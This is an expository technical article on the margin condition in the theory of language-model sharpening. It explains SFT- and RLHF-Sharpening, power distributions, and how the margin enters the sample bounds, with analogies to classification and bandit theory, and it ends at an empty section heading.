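# The margin condition on base-model probabilities in the theory of sharpening and preference learning

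## Sharpening and how its cost is counted

Sharpening trains a language model to concentrate its probability on the response that was already most likely. It is a self-improvement method, meaning the model learns from its own outputs and its own scores for them, without a person or an external checker grading the answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and proved that two kinds of training can produce a sharpened model. For one of the two, they needed a margin condition, under which the most likely response is more probable than every other response by a fixed factor.

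Huang and colleagues argue that such training saves computation. The model's probabilities already determine which response is the most likely, but finding that response can take a great deal of computation, which training does once instead of at every use. The training adds no information, because the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model cannot gain information by processing its own output.

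### The base model and its most likely response

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The theory treats the model as a function that assigns a probability π_base(y | x) to each complete response y to a prompt x. The base model is the model at the start of sharpening, whatever training it has already had. Responses are exact strings, so two solutions that differ only by a comma are different responses, each with its own probability.

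To score a given response, we run the model over it once and multiply the token probabilities. Finding the response with the highest score is much harder, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Greedy decoding avoids this search by taking the most likely token at every step, but its first token can already rule out the best response. Suppose a response starts with A with probability 0.55 or with B with probability 0.45. Eleven equally likely continuations follow A, and only one follows B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a response of probability 0.05, while the response that starts with B has probability 0.45.

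No fast algorithm can find the most likely response for every model unless P = NP. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Given a logical formula in m true-or-false variables, the proof constructs a model that first writes m random bits as a guess at values that make the formula true. The model then checks the guess, which is quick. If the guess is right, the response ends there, with probability 2^−m. If it is wrong, the model adds one more random bit, which halves the response's probability. So whenever the formula has a solution, the most likely response contains one. A fast method for finding most likely responses would therefore decide whether any given formula has a solution. That problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves all cases of it in reasonable time. Huang and colleagues prove the same hardness for a much simpler class of models,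 using a reduction from the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Both are worst-case results, and the search may still be easy for a particular model and prompt.

The running example is one prompt with 801 possible responses. One has probability 0.101, a second has 0.100, and the other 799 have 0.001 each. A single draw from this model is the most likely response about one time in ten.

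### What counts as a sharpened model

Sharpening needs a score that comes from the model itself, a self-reward. Some methods prompt the model to judge its own answers, and others count how often the same final answer comes up. The theorems of Huang and colleagues use the plainest choice, the logarithm of the base model's probability:

self-reward of y = log π_base(y | x)

In the running example, the self-rewards are −2.293 for the leading response, −2.303 for the second and −6.908 for each of the rest. The argmax response y*(x) is the one with the highest self-reward, which is also the most probable one. If several responses tie, all of them are argmax responses.

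A trained model will rarely put all of its probability on argmax responses for every prompt, so the definition has two tolerances. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives argmax responses a total probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, for instance, the model must give argmax responses a total probability of at least 0.6 on at least 95% of prompts. In the running example, training would have to raise the leading response's probability from 0.101 to at least 0.6.

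Huang and colleagues show that when the argmax response is unique, any δ below 1/2 is enough for greedy decoding to find it exactly. The probability of a whole response is a product of token probabilities, none above 1, so it cannot exceed any one of them. If the whole response has probability above 1/2, each of its tokens must also have probability above 1/2 at its step, and no other token can be as likely. Greedy decoding therefore picks the right token at the first step and, for the same reason, at every later step. The guarantee fails when the response's probability is 1/2 or less, as with the response starting with B, which has probability 0.45. Uniqueness matters because a model could reach a total of 0.6 by giving 0.3 to each of two tied responses, even though neither has probability above 1/2.

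A bound's dependence on δ matters less than it may seem, because training only has to raise the probability of the argmax response above one half. Greedy decoding then returns that response without further training.

### Counting draws

Huang and colleagues measure cost in draws from the base model. In their sample-and-evaluate framework the learner cannot look inside the model. It may take n prompts from the distribution of prompts, draw N responses to each, and read off the probability of every response it has drawn. The cost is the total number of draws,

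m = n · N

The number of draws is a lower limit on running time, since each draw takes at least one step. One can also prove that every algorithm of this kind needs at least a certain number of draws, while proving such a minimum for running time itself is very hard.

How many draws a method needs depends first on how often the argmax response turns up. If it has probability p, the average wait until it first appears is 1/p draws. The coverage coefficient is the average of this wait over prompts:

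C_cov = average over prompts x of 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)

If several responses tie for the argmax, the denominator is their total probability. In the running example, C_cov is 1/0.101, or about 9.9. This is the average number of draws needed to get the leading response, and there is still about a one in three chance that it has not appeared after ten draws.

C_cov averages the reciprocal of the argmax response's probability over prompts, so a few prompts where that probability is small can dominate it. If the probability is 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C_cov is 501. Its largest possible value is the number of possible responses, which grows exponentially with length. Hard search problems have values near this maximum. For a formula with exactly one solution, the model in the hardness proof has a C_cov of 2^m, so a bound proportional to C_cov does not contradict the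 hardness result. Huang and colleagues also prove that, for a worst-case set of models, every method in their framework needs a number of draws at least proportional to C_cov.

"Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism" suggests that C_cov may be small for ordinary language tasks, and cites experiments on repeated sampling. In the paper's own tests, for most pairings of model and task, 50 draws contained at least one correct answer on most prompts. This is weak evidence about C_cov, because a correct answer can take a vast number of forms, while the argmax response is a single string. All 50 draws could be correct without any of them being that string.

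### Two ways to train

Both training methods select a model from a model class Π, the set of models that training could produce. For a neural network, Π is roughly every setting of its weights. For simplicity, the theorems assume Π is finite. They measure its size by log |Π|, because picking out one model from a larger class requires more data.

The class must also contain the model that training aims for, and some classes don't. Huang and colleagues construct a small two-token model from a class in which every model gives the first tokens 1 and 2 equal probability. In their model, the second token is nearly certain after token 2 and uniformly random after any other first token, so the argmax response starts with 2. No model in the class can give that response a probability above 1/2, however long it is trained.

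SFT-Sharpening, the simpler method, uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. For each of n prompts, it draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest π_base(y | x), a procedure called best-of-N. It then picks the model in Π that makes the kept responses most likely. A single draw from the trained model then approximates the result of best-of-N on the base model.

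RLHF-Sharpening borrows from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn a high reward while staying close to where it began. Here the self-reward takes the place of the reward learned from people. The method looks for the model π that maximises

average self-reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the base model.

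The exact optimum of this KL-regularised objective has a simple form. For a single prompt, putting both terms under one average gives β times the average under π of (1 + 1/β) · log π_base(y | x) − log π(y | x). Up to a constant this is −β times the KL divergence from π to another distribution, the one proportional to

π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

so the objective is highest when π equals that distribution. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that it is the power distribution with exponent α = 1 + 1/β, which other researchers had used as a target for sampling without any training.

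With β = 1, the probabilities in the running example are squared and then rescaled to sum to 1. The leading response rises from 0.101 to 0.486 and the second from 0.100 to 0.476, while the other 799 together fall from 0.799 to 0.038. As β shrinks towards zero, the exponent grows and the leading response gets nearly all the probability. The margin determines how small β must be for this to happen.

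Raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power differs from lowering the temperature, which raises each next-token probability to a power separately. In the example with A and B, applying an exponent of 2 to the first token alone makes A more likely than B, with a probability of 0.60. Applying the same exponent to whole responses gives B a probability of 0.88, because A's probability is spread over eleven responses. Tomihari and Sato derive a general formula for the difference, in which the power distribution favours tokens whose continuations are more concentrated. A method that uses only next-token probabilities has no information about this concentration.

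### Whether the most likely response is a good one

The theorems are about reaching the argmax response. Whether it is also a good answer is a separate question, and an empirical one.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports that base models, sampled approximately from their power distributions without further training, reasoned about as well as models trained by reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses for four model-task pairs. Correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities, though less clearly for Phi3.5-Mini on the logic task ProntoQA.

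Results are more mixed when responses are selected by likelihood. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, compares the most likely of 50 sampled responses with greedy decoding for seven models on six tasks. In its table, accuracy rose in 24 of the 42 pairings and fell in 18. Mistral-7B gained 26.1% in relative terms on the competition problems of MATH, while GPT-3.5 lost 11.8% on the school arithmetic of GSM8K. Greedy decoding is a demanding baseline because it is itself a rough form of sharpening. The selected responses did better than ordinary sampling in every pairing. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses partly to weak base models and partly to length. Short responses tend to have higher probability, and a model that skips its working makes more mistakes.

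Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* that, on a given prompt, a small increase in the exponent raises the chance of a correct response exactly when correct responses have a higher average self-reward than incorrect ones, with both averages taken at the current exponent. For very large exponents, only the most likely correct response and the most likely incorrect one matter. Suppose that in the running example only the second response is correct. The chance of a correct response starts at 10% and rises to about 49% at an exponent of 3. It then falls to 27% at an exponent of 100 and goes to zero as the model becomes fully sharpened, so a model that fully met the definition of success would fail the task completely.

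Something like this seems to happen in practice. Xiao and colleagues tested exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy was highest at 16 on one problem, was already perfect at 2 on another, and peaked in between on several. With the best single exponent for all 20 problems, average accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with the best exponent for each problem. The sample is small, and there is some doubt about what the exponents mean, because the experiment used Karan and Du's sampler. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, find that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution on realistic compute budgets, and that best-of-N with suitable grading reproduces most of the samplers' gains. That supports picking likely responses over unlikely ones, but it is much weaker support for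 aiming at the argmax response itself.

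## The margin condition and what it requires

RLHF-Sharpening trains a model towards a high average self-reward. When another response is almost as likely as the argmax response, a model can come very close to the best possible average without ever giving the argmax response. Huang and colleagues introduce the margin condition to measure how close the two likelihoods can be.

### The condition

Let μ be the distribution that prompts come from. The condition holds with parameter γ_margin > 0 if

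max over y of π_base(y | x) ≥ (1 + γ_margin) · π_base(y′ | x)

for every response y′ that is not an argmax response, and for every prompt x in the support of μ. The support is the set of prompts that can occur, however rarely. The margin of a base model is the largest γ_margin for which all of these inequalities hold. Huang and colleagues worded the condition, their Assumption 4.2, identically in the preprint of December 2024 and in the peer-reviewed version of 2025.

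The inequality compares the argmax response with one other response at a time, so the margin on each prompt depends only on the ratio of the argmax response's probability to the runner-up's. In the running example the ratio is 0.101/0.100 = 1.01, so the margin is 0.01. The other 799 responses have no effect on the margin, although together they hold 80% of the probability. Because the margin is multiplicative, a margin of 1 means that the argmax response is at least twice as likely as any other.

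Exact ties for first place do not break the condition, because tied responses are all argmax responses and the inequality does not apply between them. This means the margin can jump. If the two leading responses in the running example had probability 0.1005 each, the runner-up would have probability 0.001 and the margin would be 99.5. Moving a tiny amount of probability from one leader to the other would reduce the margin almost to zero. The jump comes from the definition of success, which counts either response as right under an exact tie but only the more probable one under a near-tie.

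The paper's appendix restates the condition with π_base(y*(x) | x) on the left. Elsewhere in the paper, as in the coverage coefficient, this expression stands for the total probability of all tied responses. If it means the same in the appendix, the restated condition can overstate the margin when responses tie. Suppose two responses tie at 0.1000 and a third has 0.0999. The tied responses' total is about twice the third's probability, which would suggest a margin of about 1, while the condition in the main text gives a margin of 0.001. Only the main-text version supports the proof, because a model that always gave the third response would lose almost no reward.

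Requiring the inequality to hold on every prompt is strict. Suppose that on all but one of a million prompts, the argmax response is twice as likely as the runner-up, and on the last it is 1.01 times as likely. The margin is then 0.01, even if that last prompt almost never comes up. By definition, a sharpened model may fail on a fraction ε of prompts, but only weaker versions of the margin condition allow such exceptions.

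With finitely many prompts and responses, some positive margin always exists, because the argmax response on each prompt is strictly more likely than the runner-up, and the smallest of finitely many ratios above 1 is still above 1. The size of the margin is therefore what matters in practice. It could be very small for reasons that have little to do with the task. For example, a near-tie between two solutions that differ only by a comma lowers the margin just as much as a near-tie between a right answer and a wrong one.

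### The same condition in log-probabilities

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the ratio into a difference:

log π_base(y*(x) | x) − log π_base(y′ | x) ≥ log(1 + γ_margin)

The self-reward is the log-probability, so the condition sets a minimum gap in self-reward between the argmax response and every other response. For a small margin, this minimum gap is nearly equal to the margin itself, as in the running example, where it is log 1.01, or 0.00995. For larger margins it grows more slowly than the margin, reaching 0.69 for a margin of 1 and 4.61 for a margin of 99.5.

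A condition on the difference between the two probabilities would fit this reward badly. The probabilities 0.101 and 0.100 differ by 0.001, and so do 0.002 and 0.001. But the self-rewards differ by 0.00995 for the first pair and by 0.69 for the second, about 70 times as much.

Long responses make the problem worse. Suppose two responses are the same up to their last token, which has probability 0.6 in one and 0.3 in the other. The ratio of their probabilities is 2, however long the shared part is. But the difference is proportional to the probability of the shared part, so if that is 10^−20, the difference is 3 × 10^−21. The difference between the argmax response and any other can't exceed the argmax response's probability, so a minimum difference that held on every prompt would have to be tiny if any prompt called for a long response.

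The ratio also suits the power distribution that RLHF-Sharpening targets, because raising probabilities to the power α multiplies every gap in log-probability by α.

### Why a near-tie causes trouble

A model's reward gap is how far its expected self-reward falls below that of the best possible model. On a single prompt, the best possible model always gives an argmax response. In the running example, that response has a self-reward of −2.293, and the reward gaps of four other models are as follows.

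| Model | Probability of the argmax response | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 0.101 | 3.69 |
| Always gives the runner-up | 0 | 0.00995 |
| Gives the argmax response and the runner-up equally often | 0.5 | 0.00498 |
| Gives the argmax response 90% of the time, otherwise one of the 799 unlikely responses | 0.9 | 0.46 |

Replacing the base model with one that always gives the runner-up closes 99.7% of the reward gap but lowers the probability of the argmax response from about one in ten to zero. The model in the last row gives the argmax response nine times out of ten, yet its reward gap is 46 times as large as that of the model that always gives the runner-up. Expected self-reward mainly penalises very unlikely responses, and the runner-up is not one of them. Training must therefore, as Huang and colleagues put it, optimise the reward to extremely high precision before it is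 guaranteed to separate the two leading responses.

A response with probability 0.100 is practically as good as one with 0.101, judged by the base model's own probabilities. The mistake still matters because the definition of a sharpened model does not count responses whose probability is only close to the maximum.

### From a small reward gap to the right response

A margin rules out this kind of cheap mistake. Each time a model gives a response that is not an argmax response, it loses at least log(1 + γ_margin) in self-reward. On a single prompt, therefore,

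reward gap ≥ log(1 + γ_margin) · (probability of giving a response that is not an argmax response)

In the running example, a reward gap below 0.00498 guarantees that the argmax response has probability above 1/2, which is enough for greedy decoding to find it. This threshold is about 1/740 of the base model's reward gap. With a margin of 1, a reward gap below 0.35 would be enough.

The same reasoning works across many prompts. Say that a model fails on a prompt if it gives argmax responses a total probability below 1 − δ. It then gives other responses more than δ of its probability, and its reward gap on that prompt is at least δ · log(1 + γ_margin). Averaging over prompts gives

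fraction of prompts on which the model fails ≤ reward gap / (δ · log(1 + γ_margin))

where the reward gap is now the average over prompts. This is the last step in the proof that RLHF-Sharpening works, after the rest of the proof has limited the reward gap that training leaves. Huang and colleagues write γ_margin in place of log(1 + γ_margin). For margins up to 1 this changes the bound only by a constant factor, because log(1 + γ) is then at least 0.69γ. For a margin of 99.5 it would overstate the gap in self-reward more than twentyfold.

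The single-prompt inequality cannot be improved, because the model that always gives the runner-up meets it with equality. So if the margin has no lower limit, a model can have an arbitrarily small reward gap and still never give the argmax response, because the base model's top two responses can be nearly tied. This limits what one can conclude from the reward gap, but it doesn't show that the training method must fail on near-ties. Best-of-N selection, which directly compares the responses it has drawn, needs no margin.

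### Margins in classification

Statisticians had used similar conditions for years in binary classification, the problem of predicting a label Y, which is 0 or 1, from an input x. Let η(x) be the probability that the label is 1 given x. The best possible rule, the Bayes classifier, predicts 1 when η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Even this rule makes errors, because the label is random. A classifier's excess risk is its probability of error minus that of the Bayes classifier.

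Suppose η(x) = 0.505 for some input x. Predicting 1 is wrong 49.5% of the time and predicting 0 is wrong 50.5% of the time, so choosing the worse label raises the probability of error by 0.01. In general the increase is |2η(x) − 1|. The excess risk is the average of this increase over all inputs, counting it as zero where the classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier. A classifier can therefore disagree with the Bayes classifier everywhere and still have almost no excess risk, if η(x) is close to 1/2 everywhere.

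Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, work mainly with a uniform margin condition, which is

|2η(x) − 1| ≥ h for every input x

Every disagreement then contributes at least h to the excess risk, so the probability of disagreement is at most the excess risk divided by h. The sharpening proof uses the same step, with the reward gap in place of the excess risk and log(1 + γ_margin) in place of h. The sharpening condition is also uniform, since it must hold on every prompt. If a prompt has only two possible responses and their probabilities are unequal, the two conditions coincide, with h = γ_margin / (2 + γ_margin).

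The margin plays a different role in the two theories, however. Massart and Nédélec aim for a small excess risk, which is achievable without any margin. Given n labelled examples and a class of classifiers with VC dimension V, a standard measure of the richness of a class, they bound the excess risk by a constant times √(V/n). If h is larger than √(V/n), the bound improves to the order of V/(nh), apart from a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method can do essentially better in the worst case. If h is smaller than √(V/n), the margin does not change the order of the bound. So the margin speeds up learning but is not necessary for it. Agreement with the Bayes classifier is a harder goal. Dividing the improved bound by h gives a probability of disagreement of order V/(nh²), but this step requires a positive margin. Sharpening aims for agreement from the start, rather than for a small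 excess risk.

Mammen and Tsybakov had introduced a more forgiving condition in the 1990s, which limits how often near-ties occur without forbidding them. Chen and Lee (2018), in *Best Subset Binary Prediction*, relate it to a bound of the form

P(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^α for all t > 0

where X is a random input and C and α are positive constants. The larger α is, the rarer the near-ties. Pentacaput (2011), in *Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy of classification*, interprets α = ∞ as the case in which, exact ties aside, no input has η within some fixed distance of 1/2. That is the uniform condition again.

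To get from excess risk to agreement under this condition, we split the inputs into two groups. Inputs with η within t of 1/2 have total probability at most C · t^α, and we allow the classifier to be wrong on all of them. On the remaining inputs each disagreement costs at least 2t, so their share of the disagreement is at most the excess risk divided by 2t. A small t shrinks the first group and a large t makes mistakes in the second more costly. With the best compromise between them, the probability of disagreement is at most a constant times

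(excess risk)^(α / (1 + α))

For example, suppose η(X) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some inputs then have η arbitrarily close to 1/2, so the uniform condition fails for every positive h. But near-ties are rare enough that the bound holds with α = 1 and C = 2. Pentacaput's version of the inequality then limits disagreement to twice the square root of the excess risk, so an excess risk of 0.0001 means disagreement on at most 2% of inputs. Chen and Lee describe the condition as a "well-separated maximum", meaning that a classifier must mostly agree with the best one to come close to its accuracy.

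Exact ties need separate treatment here too. Pentacaput excludes them from the near-ties by requiring 0 < |η(X) − 1/2|. If exact ties have positive probability, low excess risk then no longer guarantees agreement with the Bayes classifier, because a classifier can differ from it on those inputs without increasing its risk. Chen and Lee's bound includes exact ties, and letting t go to zero shows that their probability must be zero. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting every tied response as correct.

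### Gaps between bandit arms

The closest analogue of the runner-up comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits. A learner chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each pull of an arm gives a random reward, and each arm has its own unknown average reward. In the pure exploration version, the learner tries the arms for a while, then recommends one and is judged only on that recommendation.

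*Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) defines the gap of arm i as Δ_i = μ* − μ_i, where μ_i is the arm's average reward and μ* is the highest average. The simple regret is the expected gap of the recommended arm. If an arm isn't the best, its gap is at least the smallest positive gap, so the probability of recommending such an arm is at most the simple regret divided by the smallest positive gap. Here the arms correspond to responses and their average rewards to self-rewards.

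Small gaps are expensive for a bandit learner because the rewards are noisy. The average of n noisy readings is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so telling apart two arms whose averages differ by Δ takes a number of pulls proportional to 1/Δ². *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) accordingly measures the difficulty of finding the best arm by

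H = sum over all arms except the best of 1/Δ_i²

*Thompson Sampling for (Combinatorial) Pure Exploration* (2022) cites a matching lower bound. To identify the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, any method needs on the order of H · log(1/δ) pulls, where H also includes a term for the best arm that at most doubles it. A tie for the best arm would make this H infinite, and the paper assumes the best arm is unique.

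If the 801 responses of the running example were arms, with their self-rewards as average rewards, the runner-up would contribute about 10,100 to H and the other 799 responses together about 38. Nearly all of the difficulty would therefore come from the near-tie. But in sharpening, the learner reads each self-reward exactly, so it can tell which of the two leading responses is more likely by reading each one's self-reward once.

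Bandit theory also has a version of the problem in which near-ties do little harm. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* describes a goal that lets the learner recommend any arm whose average is within ε of the best, so it doesn't need to separate arms that are closer together than ε. With ε = 0.01, recommending the runner-up in the running example would count as a success.

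## How the margin enters the bound for reward-based training

A small reward gap guarantees a sharpened model only if the gap is small compared with the margin, so a guarantee for RLHF-Sharpening must show how many draws from the base model make the gap that small. Huang and colleagues prove such a guarantee in Theorem 4.2. The number of draws grows as 1/γ², where γ is short for γ_margin, and the penalty β has to shrink in proportion to γ. More data cannot remove the need for a small β, but the 1/γ² may be due more to the method of proof than to the problem.

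### Fitting differences in log-probability

The theorem covers an offline version of RLHF-Sharpening, which collects all its data from the base model before training starts. It takes n prompts, draws two responses y and y′ to each, and reads off their probabilities, so the total number of draws is m = 2n. Training is then a regression problem. Every candidate model π has an implied reward,

r_π(y | x) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x))

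which is positive for responses that π makes more likely than the base model does and negative for those it makes less likely. The algorithm picks the model in Π that minimises the sum, over all n pairs, of

( [r_π(y | x) − r_π(y′ | x)] − [log π_base(y | x) − log π_base(y′ | x)] )²

In other words, it looks for a model whose implied rewards differ within each pair by the same amount as the self-rewards.

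The exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective, π*_β, is proportional to π_base^(1 + 1/β). Its implied reward, β log(π*_β(y | x) / π_base(y | x)), therefore equals log π_base(y | x) minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so π*_β has zero loss on any data. In the running example with β = 1, π*_β multiplies the probability of the leading response by 4.81 and that of the runner-up by 4.76. The logarithms of these factors differ by 0.00995, which is exactly the difference in self-reward.

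The cancellation matters because the constant involves a sum over all possible responses, which is far too large to compute for responses of ordinary length. The algorithm takes this step from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for training on human judgements of which of two responses is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains DPO as the solution of the KL-regularised problem read in reverse, so that one finds the reward for which a given model is best rather than the best model for a given reward. Because the constant cancels, DPO needs no separate reward model.

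Ordinary DPO uses only labels of which response won, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that its sample bounds grow exponentially with the range of the reward under the usual model of such labels. The sharpening version avoids this growth because it uses the exact size of each reward difference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) raises the concern that no theoretical guarantee links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward. Theorem 4.2 provides such a link for the squared loss, under several assumptions.

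### The assumptions and the bound

Besides the margin condition, the theorem assumes realizability, which means that Π contains π*_β. It also needs the base model's draws to be informative about every model that training might select. For a model π, let

C_π = average of π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) over prompts x and responses y drawn from π

The base model has C_π = 1. On a single prompt, a model that always gives the same response has C_π equal to one over that response's base-model probability. In the running example, this is 9.9 for the leading response and 1,000 for any of the 799 unlikely ones. The theorem assumes that C_π is at most some number C_conc for every model in Π, including undesirable ones. If Π contains a model that nearly always gives one of the unlikely responses, C_conc is close to 1,000, even though C_cov is only 9.9. Huang and colleagues expect that pessimism, a family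 of techniques that avoid relying on rewards the data barely cover, could remove the need for this assumption.

A further coefficient limits how sharply a model may cut the probability of responses that the base model gives. The theorem assumes that, for every π in Π, the average of

(π_base(y | x) / π(y | x))^β

over draws from the base model is at most C_loss, where C_loss is at least the number of possible responses |Y|. Without such a limit, a few rare pairs could have enormous differences in implied reward, and the loss on a sample of pairs would reveal little about the loss on all of them.

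The assumptions require every model in Π to satisfy these two limits and π*_β to be in Π, so they are consistent only if π*_β satisfies both limits. Lemma 4.1 shows that it does. The ratio π*_β / π_base is proportional to π_base^(1/β), so it is largest at the argmax response, where it is at most 1/π_base(y*(x) | x) because π*_β cannot exceed 1. Averaging over prompts gives C_π ≤ C_cov for π*_β. In the running example with β = 1, C_π is 4.6. For the second coefficient, the quantity being averaged is at most 1/π_base(y | x), so its average over draws from the base model is at most the sum of π_base · (1/π_base) over all responses, which is |Y|.

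Under these assumptions, and with β at most of order γδε, the selected model is (ε, δ)-sharpened with probability at least 1 − ρ after

m = Õ( C_conc · log³(C_loss · |Π| / ρ) / (γ² δ² ε²) )

draws. The symbol Õ hides constant factors and some further logarithms. To get a sense of scale, take ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4 again. With a margin of 0.1, the factor 1/(γ²δ²ε²) is 250,000. With the running example's margin of 0.01, it is 25 million.

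The logarithm of C_loss is also large, although Huang and colleagues call the dependence on C_loss fairly mild because it is only logarithmic. C_loss is at least |Y|, and for responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the natural logarithm of |Y| is about 1,080. Its cube is more than a billion. The proof gives a slightly better bound than the theorem states, with the square of a logarithm involving C_loss, multiplied by log(|Π|/ρ), but 1,080 squared is still over a million. The bound is useful for showing how the number of draws changes with the margin and the other parameters, but much less useful for estimating how many draws a real model would need.

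### From zero training loss to a sharpened model

The proof starts from the fact that π*_β is in Π and has zero loss. The selected model has the lowest loss in Π, so its loss is also zero, and it reproduces the difference in self-reward on every pair in the data. It can still be wrong on pairs outside the data.

Suppose that a model is wrong on a share q of the pairs the base model could produce. The chance that n independent pairs all miss its errors is (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). Since there are |Π| candidates, the chance that any model this bad fits all the data is at most |Π| · e^(−qn). This equals ρ when

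q = log(|Π| / ρ) / n

so, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the selected model is wrong on at most this share of pairs. Huang and colleagues work with the mean squared error instead of the share of wrong pairs, and use C_loss to control the rare pairs with very large errors. Writing L for log(C_loss · |Π| / ρ) and leaving out smaller logarithms, they find that the mean squared error is at most of order L³/n.

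This is an average over responses drawn from the base model. The reward gap depends instead on errors in the responses that the trained model gives and in those that the ideal model would give. The link between the two comes from reading the KL-regularised problem in reverse, as DPO does. The trained model is the exact optimum for its own implied reward, so it can fall short of the ideal model only to the extent that its implied reward is wrong on one of their responses, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, bounds the average error on responses from any model π:

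average error under π ≤ √(C_π · mean squared error under π_base)

C_π has to appear because the implied reward can be wrong on a response that the base model rarely gives. Suppose the implied reward is off by e on one response with base-model probability p and correct on all others. If we measure errors one response at a time, the mean squared error under the base model is p · e². A model that always gives this response has an average error of e and a C_π of 1/p, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

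The KL penalty adds a second source of lost reward, because π*_β gives up some reward to stay close to the base model. A model that gives only argmax responses has a KL divergence from the base model of log(1/π_base(y*(x) | x)) on each prompt. Its average over prompts is at most log C_cov, and therefore at most log C_conc. The penalty can justify a loss of reward no greater than β times this amount. Together,

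reward gap ≲ √(C_conc · L³ / n) + β · log C_conc

where ≲ means "at most a constant times".

The margin has played no part so far. It enters only in the last step, where the inequality from the previous section turns the reward gap into a share of prompts:

reward gap ≥ constant · γ · δ · (share of prompts on which the model fails)

For this share to be at most ε, the reward gap has to be at most of order γδε. In the running example with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, this comes to 0.0002. Both parts of the bound on the reward gap must be that small. The KL part requires β to be at most of order γδε / log C_conc, which is slightly stricter than the β in the theorem's statement, where the logarithm is missing. The regression part requires

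√(C_conc · L³ / n) ≲ γδε, and therefore n ≳ C_conc · L³ / (γ² δ² ε²)

Solving for the number of draws n squares γ, because the reward gap must shrink in proportion to γ and the bound on that gap falls only as 1/√n. Cutting the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the required number of draws by 100. With log(1 + γ) in place of γ, the factor would be about 92. The squares on δ and ε arise in the same way.

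The square comes from a square root, which appears because the proof bounds the mean squared error under one distribution and then needs the average error under another. Unlike in bandit problems, it does not come from noise, because the learner observes every self-reward exactly.

### Why β must be small even with unlimited data

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, training returns π*_β itself. Whether π*_β is sharpened depends on β and the base model alone. Raising probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β raises their ratios to the same power, so when the argmax response is unique and the runner-up sits exactly at the margin,

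odds of the argmax response over the runner-up = (1 + γ)^(1 + 1/β)

In the running example the odds start at 1.01 to 1, and a moderately small β barely changes them.

| β | Exponent 1 + 1/β | Probability of the argmax response | Probability of the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.486 | 0.476 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.732 | 0.268 |
| 0.0045 | 223 | 0.902 | 0.098 |

At β = 0.1 the 799 unlikely responses have almost no probability left, so lowering β further only serves to separate the top two. For odds of 9 to 1 between them, the exponent must be log 9 / log 1.01, or about 221, which means a β of about 0.0045. If the margin were 0.1, an exponent of 23 would be enough, and β could be ten times as large.

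A general rule for choosing β has to allow for many responses being as close to the top as the runner-up. There are at most |Y| such responses, and under π*_β each is at most (1 + γ)^−(1 + 1/β) times as likely as the argmax response. For small margins, π*_β therefore gives argmax responses a probability of at least 1 − δ once β is below roughly γ / log(|Y|/δ). In a second theorem, for a method that explores during training, Huang and colleagues set β = γ / (2 log(2|Y|/δ)). With δ = 0.1, this gives 0.0005 in the running example, about nine times smaller than necessary, because only one response there is close to the top. For 100-token responses and the same margin, it gives about 0.000005.

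Theorem 4.2 instead sets β through the reward gap, and this choice is also more conservative than the running example requires. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants, the proof requires a β of about 0.00002, even with C_cov in place of the larger C_conc. This is about 200 times smaller than the 0.0045 that produces 9-to-1 odds. A factor of 20 comes from ε, since a given loss of reward, averaged over all prompts, might be concentrated on one prompt in twenty. The other factor of 10 comes from the bound on the KL penalty. At β = 0.0045, π*_β loses about 0.001 in self-reward by sometimes giving the runner-up, while the bound β · log C_cov is 0.010.

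A smaller β requires the model class Π to contain a more extreme distribution. If the base model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its scores for the responses, π*_β has the same scores multiplied by 1 + 1/β. At 9-to-1 odds in the running example, Π must contain a model whose scores are 221 times as large as the base model's. A smaller β does not increase the number of draws in the theorem, because β does not appear in the bound on m.

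### Whether the number of draws must grow as 1/γ²

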